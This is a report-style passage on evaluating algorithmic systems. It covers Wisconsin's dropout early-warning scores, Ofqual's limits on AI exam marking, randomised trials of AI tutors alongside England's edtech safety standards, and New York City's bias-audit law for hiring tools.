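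None of this shows that the labels helped anybody. Pupils with red labels were at greater risk to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would not show it either. Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just on either side of a threshold. A pupil whose score plus the margin comes to 0.784 gets a red label, and one at 0.786 gets a yellow label. The two are practically identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the threshold is probably due to the label and whatever the school did in response.

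The researchers took the 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the threshold, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, and fitted a line on each side:

Y = α + τR + β(u − 0.785)R + γ(u − 0.785)

Y is 1 if the pupil graduated on time and 0 if not, u is the score plus the margin, and R is 1 for a red label and 0 for a yellow one. The β and γ terms allow graduation rates to slope differently on the two sides of the cutoff, and τ is the size of the jump.

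The best estimate was that labeling a student red instead of yellow raised their chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. That would be a substantial benefit, about equal to the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2-point fall to an 11.6-point rise. For yellow instead of green, the estimate was a 2.2-point rise, with an interval from a 2.7-point fall to a 7.1-point rise.

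The evidence suggests a benefit but does not establish one. The researchers would have needed roughly four times as many pupils near the threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 4.8 points. Four year groups supplied 1,888 such pupils, so the state would need about 16 year groups at that rate. The method also does not measure the effect on pupils far from the threshold, including those with the very lowest scores, whom a school might help more or might notice without any software.

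A randomised trial can answer the question more directly. The US Department of Education ran one with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, assigning roughly half of the schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or the share of pupils with low grades. One year is too short to see an effect on graduation.

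The uncertainty also matters legally. In the United States, a public body that treats people differently by race must show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout may be a compelling interest, but a follow-up article in The Markup (2023), which quoted Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out that this justification is weak if the system doesn't prevent dropout.

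### Do schools need a score for each pupil?

A system can also be useless because something simpler would do the same job. Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, could identify future dropouts nearly as well as the full set of inputs, which included data on individual pupils. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income and race that much of a pupil's risk can be predicted from the school they attend, and within a single school the available data on individuals add little. Five schools account for 10% of all dropouts in the state.

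The researchers conclude that Wisconsin could raise graduation rates at least as much by giving extra resources to struggling schools as it does by targeting individual students. They also conclude that this would cost less and that anyone could understand the reason for it. The help could start when children first enrol, instead of after years of test scores.

This is convincing for a state official dividing up a budget. It is less helpful to a counsellor who has 300 new pupils and time for 30, since school-level data give all 300 the same priority. The researchers' answer depends on the assumption that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If so, the counsellor loses little by choosing pupils on other grounds. But if tutoring mainly benefits pupils with particular problems, information about individuals is more useful, although a dropout score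 may not be the right information. The researchers warn against applying the result to places with a very different make-up, such as New York City.

### Testing for stigma

Even an accurate label can do harm. A teacher who sees a red label next to a pupil's name may expect less of the pupil, recommend easier courses or treat a missed lesson as a sign of failure. Christopher Lyons, a Black former pupil, told The Markup that the system makes pupils of colour feel "like they automatically have less". Mia Townsend, who attended schools on Milwaukee's north side, said in The Markup's *We’re Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that the state should use such data to improve conditions at schools like hers, not to label children.

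Pupils objected to the labels in these interviews, but the interviews cannot establish whether the labels changed how teachers behaved. Accuracy figures cannot establish this either, because if a label discourages pupils and they drop out, the prediction counts as accurate. The threshold comparison detects only the net effect on graduation. If extra tutoring raised the graduation rate by three percentage points and lower expectations reduced it by three, the researchers would find no effect.

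To isolate stigma, researchers could show teachers the same pupil records with the label randomly included or left out, and compare the courses and discipline the teachers recommend. They could also apply the threshold method to course placements and suspensions, especially in schools that offer no extra help after a red label. Neither study of DEWS did this, so it is still unknown whether the system stigmatised pupils.

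Unlike England, Wisconsin did not reverse course after the investigation that year. The state was still running DEWS in September 2023, when Perdomo and colleagues released the revised version of their study. They recommended correcting the differences in accuracy between groups, which the state could do by retraining the models, and giving schools clearer guidance on how to help students labeled red.

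### Why Ofqual does not let AI mark alone

Since 2020, Ofqual has also had to consider whether AI may mark exams. In September 2023 it told exam boards that using AI as the sole marker of a pupil's work breaks its rules. Those rules require human judgement and define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains. Ofqual updated its policy paper in July 2026 but said its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Exam boards may still explore using AI to check human marking, and Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) also calls it promising for training new markers.

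The rule might not have stopped the 2020 model. Ofqual (2024) distinguishes AI, which it describes as adaptive and autonomous, from statistical modelling that supports human decisions. The 2020 model followed a fixed procedure and used teachers' rankings, so it probably counts as statistical modelling.

Besides requiring human judgement, Ofqual took the precautionary view that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. In a later working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking*, Ofqual researcher Williamson (2026) points out that systems based on large language models may give the same answer different marks at different times, and that even experts can't readily explain a particular mark. Methods for explaining such systems can also mislead. This makes appeals difficult, because a pupil who challenges a mark needs to know what it was based on. But older automated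 systems, which score features chosen by their designers, are consistent and can be fully explained.

There is also some evidence of bias. In *Ofqual boss*, Ofqual's chief regulator, Bauckham (2026), cites a study by Johnson and Zhang in which a scoring algorithm "appeared to be treating different race/ethnicity groups differently". This single result shows that the problem can occur, but does not establish how common it is in current systems. Williamson's paper does not measure how well any particular model marks, and it concludes that exam boards need evidence for each qualification. Its argument about appeals is stronger than any claim about what AI cannot do, because better models would not automatically give pupils better explanations.

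The assessment industry thinks the evidence is further along. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, a trade body, describes a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked human marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of answers and passed uncertain cases to people. It rightly adds that human markers also get tired and their standards drift. But it does not name the project or say how often two human markers would have agreed on the same answers. The overall figure could also hide much lower agreement for one group of pupils.

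Exam boards could check AI marking for bias far faster than Wisconsin could check its dropout scores, because they can get a second mark from a person within days. Suppose an AI system marks one group of pupils one mark too low on average, and the differences between its marks and the human marks have a standard deviation of five. By the same standards as the earlier sample-size example, a board would need to re-mark (2.8 × 5 ÷ 1)² = 196 scripts from that group to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. But if the human markers are biased against the same pupils, the two sets of marks will agree, which is one reason Williamson does not accept agreement with human marks as sufficient proof that a system marks fairly.

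## AI tutors and England's safety standards for classroom products

An AI tutor is a chatbot that explains topics, answers questions and comments on a pupil's work. It isn't used to make decisions about pupils, as exam-grade models and dropout scores are, but it can still cause hidden harm. A pupil who gets help with every exercise hands in more correct work. If the pupil relied on the chatbot for most of the reasoning, they may have learned less than a classmate who worked alone, yet the teacher marking the exercises will see progress.

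*Cognitive offloading* means handing mental work to a tool. An accountant loses little by using a calculator because she can already add. But a pupil does exercises to learn the skill, so a correct answer has little value if the pupil didn't work it out.

### Better practice, worse test results

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024) and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023, in about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11 (roughly ages 14 to 17), according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, they practised problems and then sat a test without help. Some classes practised without AI, some with a chat window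 running OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints but withheld the answer.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as pupils without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have concluded that both chatbots were helping.

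Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answer. The hint-giving version left them to take the next step themselves, and it was also more accurate. GPT-4 on its own solved only about half of the problems, so the researchers gave the hint-giving version the right solutions, along with hints that teachers had designed. The trial did not test these changes separately, so it can't show how much of the difference came from withholding answers and how much from making fewer mistakes.

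The hint-giving version prevented a loss in test scores but produced no gain, even though its users solved more practice problems. The trial covered one subject at one school, and the test came straight after practice, so nobody knows whether the loss lasted. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did in 2023, which reduces one source of harm but makes copying the answer more tempting.

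### Trials that found gains

Several later trials have been more favourable. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who were allowed to use AI while studying scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, and 3.9 points higher on another test a week later.

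The time limit may help to explain this. Both groups studied for about as long, but students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. A pupil doing homework, by contrast, can stop once the answers are in. Most students with AI asked it for explanations, while a few had it write for them. Those few handed in better essays on the day, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. This last finding is weak because it rests on about seven students (9% of the AI users), who chose for themselves how to use the tool.

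Two trials tested AI tutors on UK school pupils. In one, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) studied 165 pupils at five secondary schools who used Eedi's maths website. Some pupils chatted with human tutors. For others, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted the messages and human tutors checked them before sending. Pupils in the LearnLM group solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7% for those with only human tutors. The result is encouraging for supervised AI, although the companies were testing their own products.

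*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared pupils who revised for GCSE science with an AI tutor called Medly with a control group who revised in their usual way. The Medly group scored 13.95 on the final test and the control group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. But 31% of the 929 pupils who took the first test did not take the last one, and the control group lost more pupils (33%) than the Medly group (28%). If the extra pupils who stayed in the Medly group were all its top scorers, leaving them out would cut the gain from 2.6 marks to about 1.4, assuming scores follow a normal distribution. The uneven losses alone therefore probably don't explain the result, but different kinds of pupil may have left each group.

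Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial in Nigeria, where pupils gained from after-school English sessions in which teachers guided their use of Microsoft Copilot. Other recent results are closer to the Turkish one. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people did better at maths and reading with AI, then persisted less and did worse without it.

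In the school trials with favourable results, pupils used a product built for teaching or had an adult guiding them. These trials are therefore weak evidence about how a general chatbot affects a pupil using it alone at home. No trial covered here followed pupils through several years of school.

### What England asks of suppliers

England's Department for Education now asks suppliers for much the same design as the hint-giving version in the Turkish trial. Its *Generative AI* (2025) guidance at first covered matters such as filtering, security and privacy. More than 1,000 pupils then discussed AI in schools, according to the department's *Generative AI in Education* (2026). On 19 January 2026, more than two years after the Turkish trial, the department added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

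Under the section on cognitive development, a product for pupils should not give full solutions by default. It should start with hints, ask the pupil to attempt a step and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also detect offloading, for example when a pupil pastes text into an answer box. Suppliers should have experts monitor the tool's effect on children's development, and publish a plan that lists the outcomes they will measure and the review dates.

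That plan could reveal lost learning, but the supplier chooses what to measure. A supplier could pick the number of exercises pupils get right, which rose in Turkey while test scores fell.

The section on emotional and social development tells suppliers not to present software as a person. It rules out phrases such as "I think" and most names and avatars, except in short role-play exercises. Products should have time limits that pupils can't bypass, and should alert the school's safeguarding lead (the member of staff responsible for child protection) to signs of emotional dependence. For mental health, products should detect signs of distress, such as mentions of self-harm or a jump in night-time use, and direct the pupil to human help. Suppliers should also publish a crisis protocol.

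The rules on manipulation cover products for teachers as well as pupils. They prohibit flattery, unjustified confidence, the use of guilt or fear to motivate, and designs that prolong use to raise revenue.

The standards call for "sufficient" testing with a diverse and realistic range of users, repeated before each new version is released. Retesting matters because a new underlying model can change how readily a tutor gives away answers, which is a form of drift. But the standards don't specify how many users to include or what result counts as a pass. Products for pupils should also log prompts and responses, and give teachers figures on cognitive offloading, emotional engagement and the time each pupil spends using them.

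| Standard | Can a supplier show compliance before sale? | Can a school check? | Who enforces any overlapping law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive development | Yes for hints before answers; the effect on learning needs a trial | It can try to extract an answer, but can rarely measure learning | No regulator named |
| Emotional and social development | Yes for wording, avatars and time limits; not for dependence that builds over months | Mostly, by using the product | The ICO, for personal data |
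| Mental health | Partly, with scripted conversations | It sees the alerts but not the cases the product missed | Ofcom, the communications regulator, for harmful content in some products |
| Manipulation | Partly, with scripted conversations | Only obvious cases | No regulator named |
| Testing | Yes, by publishing methods and results | Only if the supplier shares them | Equality and product safety law cover parts of it |
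| Logging and reporting | Yes | It can see the reports, but not easily whether they are accurate | The ICO, for personal data |

The standards themselves are guidance that nobody enforces, and a school may buy a product that fails them. The figures on offloading go to each school's teachers, not to a central body, so nobody has to compare results across schools.

### Evidence that products comply

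Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), which by its own count serves 2,300 schools, published a table of how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department develop the standards. A supplier's own declaration is weak evidence. Teachmate's platform is also for teachers, while most of the new sections concern products for pupils. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet the new requirements.

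Certification may not show whether a product meets the standards either. The EDDS Institute told MPs that existing schemes rely heavily on vendors' documents, with little independent checking of how systems behave. In autumn 2026 the department was still working out how to illustrate compliance. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, issued jointly with the department, invited people to make up products that meet the standards, fail them or fall somewhere in between, and excluded reviews of real products.

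The department is now consulting on its own certification scheme. Kenney's *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (2026) reported the idea in October, when it was unclear whether companies would have to take part. Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026) reports that, under the plans of 10 November, the department would run the scheme and could make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. The proposals cover AI tutors and would require companies to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

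A compulsory scheme would give the standards an enforcer. Certifiers could easily catch a tutor that hands out answers, but they would need results from tests that pupils took without the tutor to tell whether its hints left them knowing less. Those results may be hard to get, as *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed*, a scoping report for a government test programme, found that the industry has struggled to produce good evidence of its products' effects.

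### Logs, surveys and unaided tests

Usage logs are the easiest way to look for lost learning. They cover every pupil, and a developer can search them daily for requests such as "generate the full answer". But they don't measure what pupils learned, and a tutor's log won't show that a pupil typed in answers from another chatbot.

Researchers can sometimes work around that gap. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* used data from millions of interactions with a commercial maths platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The platform did not record whether students used a chatbot, so the researchers compared problems that were easier and harder for AI to solve, and supervised with unsupervised work. They concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned. The study covers far more students and a far longer period than the Turkish trial,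 but its conclusion depends on nothing else having changed in the same pattern.

Pupils can report things that logs don't record, such as whether they enjoy a tutor or feel they depend on it, but they are less reliable judges of their own learning. KQED reported that in Turkey, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving version wrongly thought they had done better on the test. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, undergraduates who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those who had not used it overestimated it. Without a test, a school can't tell whether the pupils it surveys are judging their learning accurately.

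Only an unaided test measures the loss directly, and it gives a result within days, whereas Wisconsin had to wait years to learn which pupils graduated. The difficulty is numbers. Suppose a tutor lowers scores by 0.2 standard deviations. By the same standards as the earlier sample-size example, detecting the loss takes

n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 392

pupils in each group, with and without the tutor. A school that splits a year group of 200 in half could reliably detect only a loss of about 0.4 standard deviations, twice as large. If whole classes use the tutor or go without it, the numbers rise further, because pupils in a class share a teacher and tend to have similar results. With classes of 25 and a modest similarity (a correlation of 0.1), each group needs about 1,330 pupils, or 53 classes. Adjusting for pupils' earlier marks brings this down, but it remains a job for a developer, a large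 group of schools or the government.

The methods work best together. A jump in answer requests can show a developer where to look, and a test taken without the AI tutor can then show whether pupils are learning less.

### Separate baselines and a duty to look

An average over all users can hide a change among children, just as a hospital's overall sensitivity can hide a fall in one subgroup of patients. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, therefore propose continuous monitoring with a separate baseline for each stage of life. The same rise in session length might indicate healthy interest in adults but dependency in teenagers. Simulated users would first probe a system for faults, then experts such as child psychologists would investigate, and monitoring would continue after release. An outside body with no financial ties to the developer would carry out the testing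 and monitoring.

Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that the link between offloading and lost skill in learners is still a hypothesis, because the research they draw on studied adults. The Turkish trial makes the hypothesis more plausible, since its pupils were still learning the maths they offloaded, but the long-term effect remains untested. Williams and Scurrell also concede that monitoring can't easily separate the effect of AI from other influences, such as schooling, and that audits can become a ritual that produces documents without making anyone safer.

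Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers have a duty to look for such effects even if they never promised to. People who use an assistant for months, such as an AI tutor, come to rely on a system that the developer controls and that they can't check for themselves. Lange therefore thinks that the developer owes them duties similar to those a trustee owes a beneficiary. One is a duty of care, which includes looking for opaque harms, because the developer holds the records of many users. A developer that could detect such a harm but doesn't look has failed in its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

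The comparison with a trustee is imperfect for schools, because the school usually chooses the tutor and so shares responsibility for it. But a school has only its own pupils' results and, given the sample sizes above, can learn little from them. Lange limits the duty to what is reasonable, and wants independent reviewers to examine any claim that monitoring would cost too much. The reviewers would have access to the developer's data and cost models, and the right to publish their findings.

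### Pupils' privacy and schools' time

Lange accepts that a duty to know is also a form of power over users, since looking for hidden harm requires developers to watch people more closely. England's standards have the same tension. They call for products that log what pupils type and detect signs of distress and late-night use, while storing as little personal data as possible. Pupils who know that a message may trigger an alert may stop confiding in the tutor, or switch to a chatbot that no school monitors. The companies that would hold these records have also had compliance problems. Lucas reports that ministers proposed certification after the ICO found recurring gaps in compliance.

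This objection is much stronger against emotional monitoring than against checks on learning. Software can detect distress only by analysing what a child writes, whereas a developer can detect lost learning from just each pupil's test score and use of the tutor, labelled with a code that only the school can match to a name. The developer can publish results only for large groups, because people might recognise a pupil in a small one.

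Schools would also have to act on what the monitoring finds. If a tutor wrongly flags 2% of a school's 1,000 pupils each week, the safeguarding lead gets 20 false alarms, which take five hours to handle at 15 minutes each. The standards say that reports on blocked content should not burden staff too much, but set no limit on false alarms. *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance* (Tes, 2026) reports that MPs have heard that school leaders are struggling to respond to the growth of AI.

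Checks on learning need not add much work, because schools already set tests that pupils take without AI. But schools lack a record of which classes used an AI tutor, and a comparison group of similar classes that did not. The government's planned AI tutoring programme for disadvantaged pupils could provide both. If the Department for Education (DfE) picked half of the schools at random to start a term early, it could compare ordinary test results in the two halves before the other schools started. Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reports that human tutors have asked ministers to consult them before the programme begins and fear that the tools will lack human oversight.

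## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

England's standards for AI tutors let suppliers choose what to measure, but New York City's law on hiring software specifies the measurement and requires employers to publish the results. Since July 2023, employers there have needed a yearly *bias audit* of certain screening tools. The audit, usually done by an outside auditor, calculates how a tool's results differ between groups. A few months after the law took effect, researchers looked for audits from 391 employers and found 18.

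### What employers must do

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* in November of that year. The law covers "automated employment decision tools" that employers and employment agencies use to screen people for jobs or promotion in the city. It defines these as tools that produce a simplified output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. It excludes spreadsheets, calculators and junk mail filters.

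An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary on its website with the audit's date, the source of the data and the results for each group.

At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A notice on the employer's careers page is enough. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

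The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law places these duties on the deployer, so it does not require a developer that sells the same faulty tool to 100 employers in the city to audit it.

### How an employer can decide that it is exempt

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer has to do one of three things:

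- rely on the tool's output alone
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's opinion.

Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first gives the score a weight of 50%, a recruiter's rating 30% and a writing test 20%. The second gives the score 40%, the rating 40% and the test 20%. Although a low score could lead either employer to reject an applicant, only the first needs an audit, because the second gives the score no more weight than the recruiter's rating.

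Few employers write down exact weights, which leaves even more room for interpretation. If recruiters open only the 100 highest-ranked of 1,000 applications, the ranking has in effect eliminated the other 900. The employer could still describe the ranking as one factor among several. Applicants have no formal way to challenge that description, and most would never hear of it.

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" test, because they expected employers to use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep it, and DCWP did. Some people familiar with the law's drafting told the researchers that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The first draft of the rules had also covered employers who use a tool's output to "modify" a conclusion,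 but the final version covers only those who use it to overrule one.

Not every change favored the industry, as DCWP widened its definition of machine learning in the final version. The law's scope also needed some limit, because covering all the software a recruiter uses would require audits of many tools that barely affect anyone's chances.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main figure is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often:

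impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

In an example from DCWP's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is their selection rate divided by the White rate, or about 0.84. Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

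US employers often check such figures against the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests *disparate impact*. Under this legal theory, a neutral practice can discriminate if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without sufficient justification. A ratio of 0.84 would pass and one of 0.75 would not, but neither would settle whether the employer had broken the law.

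Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In DCWP's second example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with those results could keep using the tool under the law as long as it published them, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, instead of comparing selection rates. This can miss a gap among the highest scores, which often matter most. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The two shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

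### How pooled results hide a harm

An audit can combine results from many jobs and employers. In the following invented example, one tool screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.83 |
| Job B | 40 of 400 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 500 (20%) | 205 of 500 (41%) | 2.05 |

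Women do worse than men in each job, and in job B they pass at half the men's rate. But in the combined figures they pass at twice the men's rate, because most women applied for job A, where the tool passes about half of the applicants, and most men applied for job B, where it rejects nine in ten. An audit of the combined figures would report an impact ratio of 1.00 for women and 0.49 for men. An employer that relied on that audit might try to correct a bias against men.

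A better calculation compares women with men within each job before adding up the results. If women had passed at the men's rate in each job, 240 would have passed in job A and 10 in job B, or 250 in all. Only 205 did, so the ratio is 205 ÷ 250 = 0.82. That is still above four-fifths, so the employer would also need to look at job B separately to see how badly women do there.

A milder version of this problem was also present in the pymetrics records. The overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold, and researchers found the larger gaps only when they looked at each position separately.

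DCWP's rules allow this kind of pooling and do not require separate results for each job. An employer can rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if the employer has added its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead. The summary must then explain why and describe how the auditor obtained the test data. The rules don't define "statistically significant".

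Pooling has a good purpose, because small samples reveal little. Suppose a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, exactly at the four-fifths line. By the same standards as the earlier sample-size example, detecting that gap takes

n = 2.8² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

men and as many women. If the tool passes 10% of men and 8% of women, the ratio is the same but the number rises to about 3,200 of each. Few employers get that many applications for one job. They need to pool data, but an auditor can do so and still compare men and women within each job, as in the calculation that gave 0.82.

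### What the audits leave out

The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity. They do not have to cover disability, religion or age, which is central to the lawsuit against Workday. A tool that rejected everyone over 50 could have an impact ratio of 1.00 for every group in its audit. This is plausible, since a 2023 settlement with the federal employment regulator involved software that automatically rejected older applicants.

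Even for sex and race, the data can be incomplete. Auditors leave out applicants whose sex or race is unknown and report only how many there were, and the rules set no limit on that number. Auditors may also skip the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids erratic results from tiny samples, but it leaves the least evidence about how the tool treats the smallest groups.

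The audits also do not measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A program that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1.00, given enough applications. A program that misread career changers' résumés equally often for men and women of every race would also do well in the audit. If two groups have different selection rates, the ratio alone can't show whether the tool treats equally qualified people differently. Experiments with matched résumés can test that more directly.

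### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job applicant could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After the researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers, they had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

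It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, but the study can't show that. The researchers list seven explanations for a missing audit or notice. The employer may:

- not use such a tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that its tool is exempt
- still be looking for an auditor
- have done an audit and kept it private
- have sent notices by email or post
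- have put the documents where nobody can find them.

Some of the missing audits are violations and others are lawful. If only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean that 90% of those employers had published one. If 200 did, the figure would be 9%. Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer. The researchers call this *null compliance*, because the absence of an audit is evidence of neither compliance nor violation.

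Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, but their replies don't establish whether it did. The sample came mostly from companies that recruit Cornell students, so it may not represent other employers, such as those hiring warehouse or restaurant staff.

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

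The law gives employers a reason to publish good results and hide bad ones. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of violations at $547,500, or $1,500 a day, and note that a discrimination case could cost much more. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant bring one. Selective publication fits the pattern in the published audits, but so would pooling that hid gaps in particular jobs, and the study can't separate the two.

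### What auditors told researchers

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists who worked with the law. Most liked its aims but thought it worked badly.

The main practical problem was getting data, because employers have the legal duty to have tools audited but vendors often hold the records. One auditor described the vendor as "our only adversarial" party and said the audit team had to be aggressive to get what it needed. Other auditors encountered non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers. The city could not easily have put the duty on vendors, since many are based elsewhere.

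Auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing data. One said that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that would give "stellar results", because the rules barely address sampling. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the researchers say the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex, so it assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women, as in the national population, but an audit based on that assumption can't measure how a tool treats men and women.

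Auditors were also not always independent. Some employers had another department do the audit and considered that independent, despite the rule against auditors employed by the company. Many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with. One defended this by saying that helping clients improve their data management made a better audit possible. That may well be true, but an auditor who hopes for more consulting work also has a reason not to upset the client.

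These accounts from 16 people in the law's first months show that the rules allowed serious errors that a reader of the published summary would not notice. They can't establish how common each problem was.

### Two complaints in two years

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Its commissioner told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach" and said there had been few complaints.

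In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined this approach over the two years from July 2023. The agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company blog post. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 helpline, nine went to the wrong place. In one call, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

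Misrouted calls can explain only part of why there were so few complaints. If real callers did no better than the testers, the two complaints that got through would mean about eight attempts, still very few for a city with thousands of employers. A more likely explanation is that applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them, let alone that the law required an audit. The lack of complaints therefore doesn't show that the law is working well, since there would also be few complaints if nobody could see the violations.

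DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise that Mayuga said the agency lacked.

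The 17 potential violations have not been proven. But these 32 companies were the easiest to check, because researchers and civil liberties campaigners had already collected their audits. The review could not detect employers that used a covered tool and published nothing. To find them, DCWP would have to ask employers which tools they use. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

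### What the city changed in 2026

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to send complaints to the right staff, train those staff, check whether companies renew their audits each year, and use more interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

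These refusals matter more than the promises, because better complaint handling helps only applicants who already suspect a violation, and few do. Yearly checks of published audits would catch audits that have lapsed, but not employers that never published one.

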